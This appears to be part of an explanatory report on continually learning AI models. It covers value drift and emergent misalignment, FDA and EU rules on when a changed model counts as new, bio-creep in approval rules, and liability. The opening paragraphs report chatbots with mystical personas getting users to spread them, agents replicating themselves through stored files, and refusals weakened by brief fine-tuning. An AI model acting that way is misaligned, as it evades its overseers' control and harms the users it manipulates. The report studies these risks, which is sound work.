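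Most simply, lessons from one job could spread to other behaviour. Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad conduct can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Nobody can yet reliably predict which jobs customers assign will have this effect. Jobs that last for weeks might also reward a model for planning towards distant outcomes. The rise in harmful compliance after ordinary instructions is a small example of an unintended lesson, though it concerns obedience more than values.

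A model might also revise its values by thinking about them. Philosophers call this value systematisation, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. A person with many ordinary moral intuitions might decide that they are all special cases of maximising welfare. This could lead the person to care more about animals, or to endorse something monstrous in the name of ending suffering.

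Several things could prompt an AI agent to reflect in this way. It may find that being helpful conflicts with being harmless, and rank one above the other. It may have to act where human preferences are unclear. Developers may also encourage reflection, as Anthropic does when it writes in Claude's constitution that it hopes the model will endorse its core values after careful thought. A change in beliefs could also lead an agent to reconsider its values. An agent that values conscious welfare might conclude that consciousness doesn't exist, and then keep its old concern, attach it to something else, or decide that nothing matters. A learning agent could carry such conclusions into all its later work, whereas a chatbot with fixed weights and no memory loses them when the conversation ends.

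The LessWrong post acknowledges that other researchers disagree on this point. An agent needs to question its plans to work well, but that doesn't mean it will question the goals its developer gave it. The post also says that some systematisation is desirable, and that thorough character training might keep reflection from overturning a model's values.

Finally, values could spread from one copy of a model to another. Today this needs human help. Some chatbots have taken on mystical personas and persuaded users to post text online that brings out the same persona in other conversations. If many copies shared a memory or weight updates, they could influence one another directly. Alex Mallen, whose argument the post summarises, thinks a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread, because it gives an agent a motive to pass it on.

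Stored text is easier to inspect than a weight update, but it is also easier to copy. An agent whose whole character is stored in a few files could reproduce itself without anyone stealing its weights. Updating one shared model on all its users' conversations can be dangerous even if the model has no goals, because what it learns from one person can affect its answers to everyone else.

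## When does the law treat a changed model as a new one?

A chatbot's refusals may weaken through use while its name and version number stay the same. Regulators then have to decide whether it is still the product they assessed. The most detailed rules cover medical devices in the United States and high-risk AI systems in the European Union. They usually treat a changed product as the same one if the developer described the change in advance and the assessment covered it, however much the product's parameters change. An unplanned change that affects safety generally requires a new assessment.

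### From locked algorithms to approved plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally approved only "locked" algorithms, which don't change after approval. A manufacturer that wanted to change one significantly had to apply again. In April 2019, an FDA discussion paper contrasted locked algorithms with adaptive ones, which keep learning, and proposed that the agency approve a plan for future changes together with the device. Congress put the idea into law in December 2022. A manufacturer can now make a significant change without a new application if it follows a plan that the FDA has already authorised.

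The agency explains how to write such a plan in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The National Law Review dates the current edition to 18 August 2025, and the FDA's 2025 summary lists the same three parts. The table illustrates these parts with an invented plan for the earlier medical screening model, which flags 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones.

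| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, how often it happens, and whether it is automatic and the same at every site | Each clinic's copy re-estimates its normalisation statistics every night, within fixed limits |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and install the change, with pass marks set in advance | The software installs the update only if it flags at least 88% of ill patients and at most 22% of healthy ones in a labelled test |
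| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination | Fewer false alarms from a new scanner, but a risk of missing faint shadows |

If an update fails its test for a reason the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the update out. The guidance isn't binding, but departing from an authorised plan can make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek to seize it.

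The FDA wants plans to contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The changes must stay within the device's intended use. "The model will improve with experience" would be a poor description because it doesn't identify what will change or what result would count as a failure.

### Updates without a person in the loop

In the 2024 text, the FDA says it will consider plans in which a device's software updates itself, whether once a year or continuously. It warns that these devices are more complex, suggests limits on what the updates may do, and encourages manufacturers to discuss them with the agency before applying.

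A device that learned only from unlabelled inputs would have trouble following the protocol. Without labels, software can check that the normalisation statistics are within their limits, but not that the model still flags 88% of ill patients. Stored scans with known diagnoses would help, but the FDA expects test data to represent current patients and conditions. If a clinic buys a new scanner, for example, someone has to determine which patients scanned on it are ill. Doing this every night at every clinic would cost far more than the update.

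Manufacturers have a legal route for a device that learns in use, but we know of no such device that the FDA has authorised. In late 2024, Jessica Paulsen, an FDA digital health official, said the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, from June 2026, counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, apparently none of them generative.

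Few manufacturers have obtained plans even for ordinary updates. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that 72% of the authorised plans in one study noted an impact assessment, although the FDA recommends one for every plan. The rules may develop further, as an FDA discussion paper (2026) considers ways to monitor generative devices after release, with closer monitoring for higher risks.

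### Ten approvals, ten points lost

Approving changes one at a time can let a device deteriorate without any single bad decision. Suppose the screening model flags 90% of ill patients, and each new version is allowed to flag one percentage point less than the last. After ten approvals, the share could fall to 80%, so the model would miss 200 of every 1,000 ill patients instead of 100. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep", and it can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the one before.

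In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the problem using two measures, sensitivity (the share of ill patients whom a test flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients whom it clears). They counted a new version as acceptable if it was better on one measure and no more than five points worse on the other.

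In one simulation, the manufacturer offered versions that each lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two. Every two steps left both measures 1.25 points lower, though each step looked acceptable compared with the previous version. In another simulation, the versions improved at first and then alternately got worse and better. These are the average sensitivities at the end:

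| What a new version has to be acceptable against | Gradual decline | Rises and falls |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the simulation of gradual decline, comparing each version only with the last one allowed a loss of more than seven points. Comparing each version with the original prevented most of that loss but did badly in the other simulation, because a version could lose most of the earlier improvements and still beat a poor original. Only comparing each version with every approved version did well in both.

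The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original and the previous version. This is better than using either alone, but a model can still gradually lose its improvements. Suppose the original flags 80% of ill patients and later versions raise this to 90%. If each new version is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten more versions could bring the rate back to 80% and still pass both tests. A manufacturer can prevent this by also comparing each new version with the best one so far.

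Repeated testing is also a problem because each test has some chance of passing a bad version by luck. Feng and colleagues' rule that checks every approved version therefore limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of about 15 rounds. Each test uses part of this error budget, which becomes available again once the test is outside the window. With an unlimited window, the budget would run down and good updates would rarely pass. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could review the device thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

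All these comparisons need patients whose true condition is known. By Hoeffding's formula, bounding one version's sensitivity to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 15,000 ill patients. Diagnoses can also take a long time. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for cancer that is checked against whether the patient is diagnosed within 30 months, and the test result may change what doctors look for.

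The guarantees also assume that conditions stay roughly constant. When Feng and colleagues varied which of two versions was better over time, the rule that checked every approved version averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) tries to design approval rules that cope with such shifts. Test-time adaptation is most useful when conditions change, which is when the simpler approval rules lose their guarantees.

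### Substantial modification in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider can sell a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk rules or alters its intended purpose. A system changed in this way counts as new, and Article 43(4) requires another assessment even if the system stays with its current user.

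The same article makes an exception for systems that keep learning. A change isn't substantial if the provider determined it in advance and included it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory text, describes such learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper that drew on input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, adds that the changes have to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, so the exception doesn't cover everything a system might learn.

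Article 15(4) also requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose a hospital investigates only the patients its screening model flags. Ill patients the model misses may then appear healthy in the records, and learning from those records would teach the model to miss more such patients. Pseudo-labelling carries the same risk, though it is less clear whether a pseudo-label counts as an "input" under the article.

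The high-risk duties don't apply yet. After a political agreement in May 2026, an amending law postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) reports these dates.

### The update that changed somebody else's system

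The definition is easiest to apply when a system is used for a new purpose. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys software to rank outside applicants and then uses it to judge employees for promotion, with new data and a video analysis feature. This is probably a substantial modification. Retraining the same tool on the last twelve months of applications is harder to classify, because it looks like maintenance but can change how accurately the tool ranks applicants from different groups.

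Providers can influence which changes make a model count as new, because the first assessment sets the baseline. A provider that describes a wide range of changes at the start will need fewer reassessments later, but has to show that the whole range is safe. For an adapting model, a wide range is hard to support with evidence. In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes count. CERRE suggests that the guidelines list changes that do and don't count, as guidance on medical software already does.

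A planned update to one system can also cause problems in another that nobody has changed. CERRE imagines a hospital where system A estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and system C uses that estimate to decide how sensitive its alarms should be on the ward. An update that makes A more accurate for elderly patients may move some of them into a lower risk class. C then sets less sensitive alarms for those patients and may warn staff too late. The update to A followed its plan and C's software stayed the same, so neither has clearly undergone a substantial modification.

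The definition also applies only to changes in the system itself. If the hospital's patients become older and a frozen model makes twice as many mistakes, the model is still the same product. That failure has to be detected through other duties, such as monitoring after release.

### Models without an assessed purpose

A chatbot sold for general use has no assessed purpose to serve as a baseline, so the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models rely partly on computing power. Under them, a model that its original provider trains further remains the same model, even after release. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version if the further training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

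A small update can be harmful and still fall far below this threshold. In Antonelli and colleagues' tests, two training steps on a single short request were enough to weaken Llama 3 8B's refusals. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so one pass over 1,000 tokens with this 8-billion-parameter model takes about 5 × 10¹³ operations. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, and a third of that computation is about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, or five billion times as much.

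The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has explored measuring changes in behaviour instead. One approach compares two versions' capabilities or individual answers, and another uses proxies based on how the model was altered. Comparing the versions could have detected the lost refusals if the tests included harmful requests.

Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, companies that sign the safety chapter agree to update a model's safety report if they have reason to believe that the report's case for acceptable risk no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed the model's capabilities. Like OpenAI's similar commitment, this depends on the company noticing the change. For their most capable models, the companies also agree to provide updates at least every six months, with some exceptions.

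California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning. The developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law sets no numerical test for "substantially modified", and large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. New York took a similar approach in the final version of its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models" (April 2026). These rules work best when a developer releases distinct versions, because a model that changes with every conversation has no obvious moment at which the developer deploys a modified version.

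Wilf-Townsend warns that thresholds based on training would become less reliable if models gained abilities while in use, and that there could eventually be at least as many models as users. An October 2026 opinion article in the Indian newspaper Mint makes a similar point with an experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A model with one billion parameters at first solved none of a set of test puzzles, but solved more than 70% after training on notes it had written for itself. The result shows that size at release can be a poor guide to later ability, though success on one kind of puzzle doesn't show that small models will become dangerous.

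### Who is liable for what a model learns?

Even if regulators never treat the changed model as new, a court may have to decide who pays for the harm it causes. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent uses it. Over time, the agent unintentionally teaches the model, through use, to discriminate illegally against clients.

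The case for holding the developer liable is that it understands the model best and chose to let it learn. It can limit what updates may change, test whether its safeguards still work afterwards, or keep the parameters fixed. It can also spread the cost of accidents across all its customers. But the developer's precautions worked at release, and it may have no access to a copy that runs on the agent's own computer. That defence is much weaker if the developer hosts every copy or combines all its users' conversations into one shared update.

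An intermediary such as the insurance software company chose to adapt a general tool to an industry with particular risks. It should know the discrimination rules that apply to insurance, and it could use its customer relationship to check the agent's copy. But it may not be able to see or control the original model's weights. Holding it liable for every failure could also discourage small companies from building specialised tools.

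The user caused the change by using the model, and may be the only person who knows what it has been learning from. Wilf-Townsend sees a strong argument for holding users liable when they deliberately train a model to break the law, though some will be hard to find or unable to pay. The argument is weaker for accidental changes, because an ordinary user can't test a model for racial bias and may never know that it has changed.

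Writing in Mint, a partner at the law firm Trilegal nevertheless proposes making deployers strictly liable, meaning liable even if they took every precaution. The partner compares this to electricity, where the power company is responsible for the supply up to the meter and the household for the wiring and appliances beyond it. Developers would have to build safeguards that withstand continual learning, but the law would then protect them from claims over what others taught their models. The partner argues that the threat of serious liability would make deployers cautious.

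This works better for a hospital or law firm than for a lone insurance agent, because a large organisation can buy insurance and hire people to test its model. The comparison with electricity is less convincing when safeguards fail. An electrician can inspect a house's wiring, but nobody can easily tell from a model's weights whether it stopped refusing a request because the developer's training was fragile or because the deployer's data were unusual. If ordinary use can remove the safeguards, they don't meet the article's own condition for ending the developer's liability.

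Dividing liability according to control seems fairer than assigning it all to one party. The developer would be responsible for making sure safeguards survive ordinary use, the intermediary for the changes it makes and the industry it chooses, and the deployer for deliberate misuse and ignoring warnings. This requires a record of how each copy changed, and Wilf-Townsend notes that continuous monitoring of individual copies could threaten users' privacy. The insurance agent's records, for example, would probably contain clients' personal details.

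The AI Act could complicate this division further. A third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. If a hospital's ordinary use pushes a learning system past its assessed limits, it is unclear whether the hospital made the modification or the original provider did, by supplying the software that carried it out.
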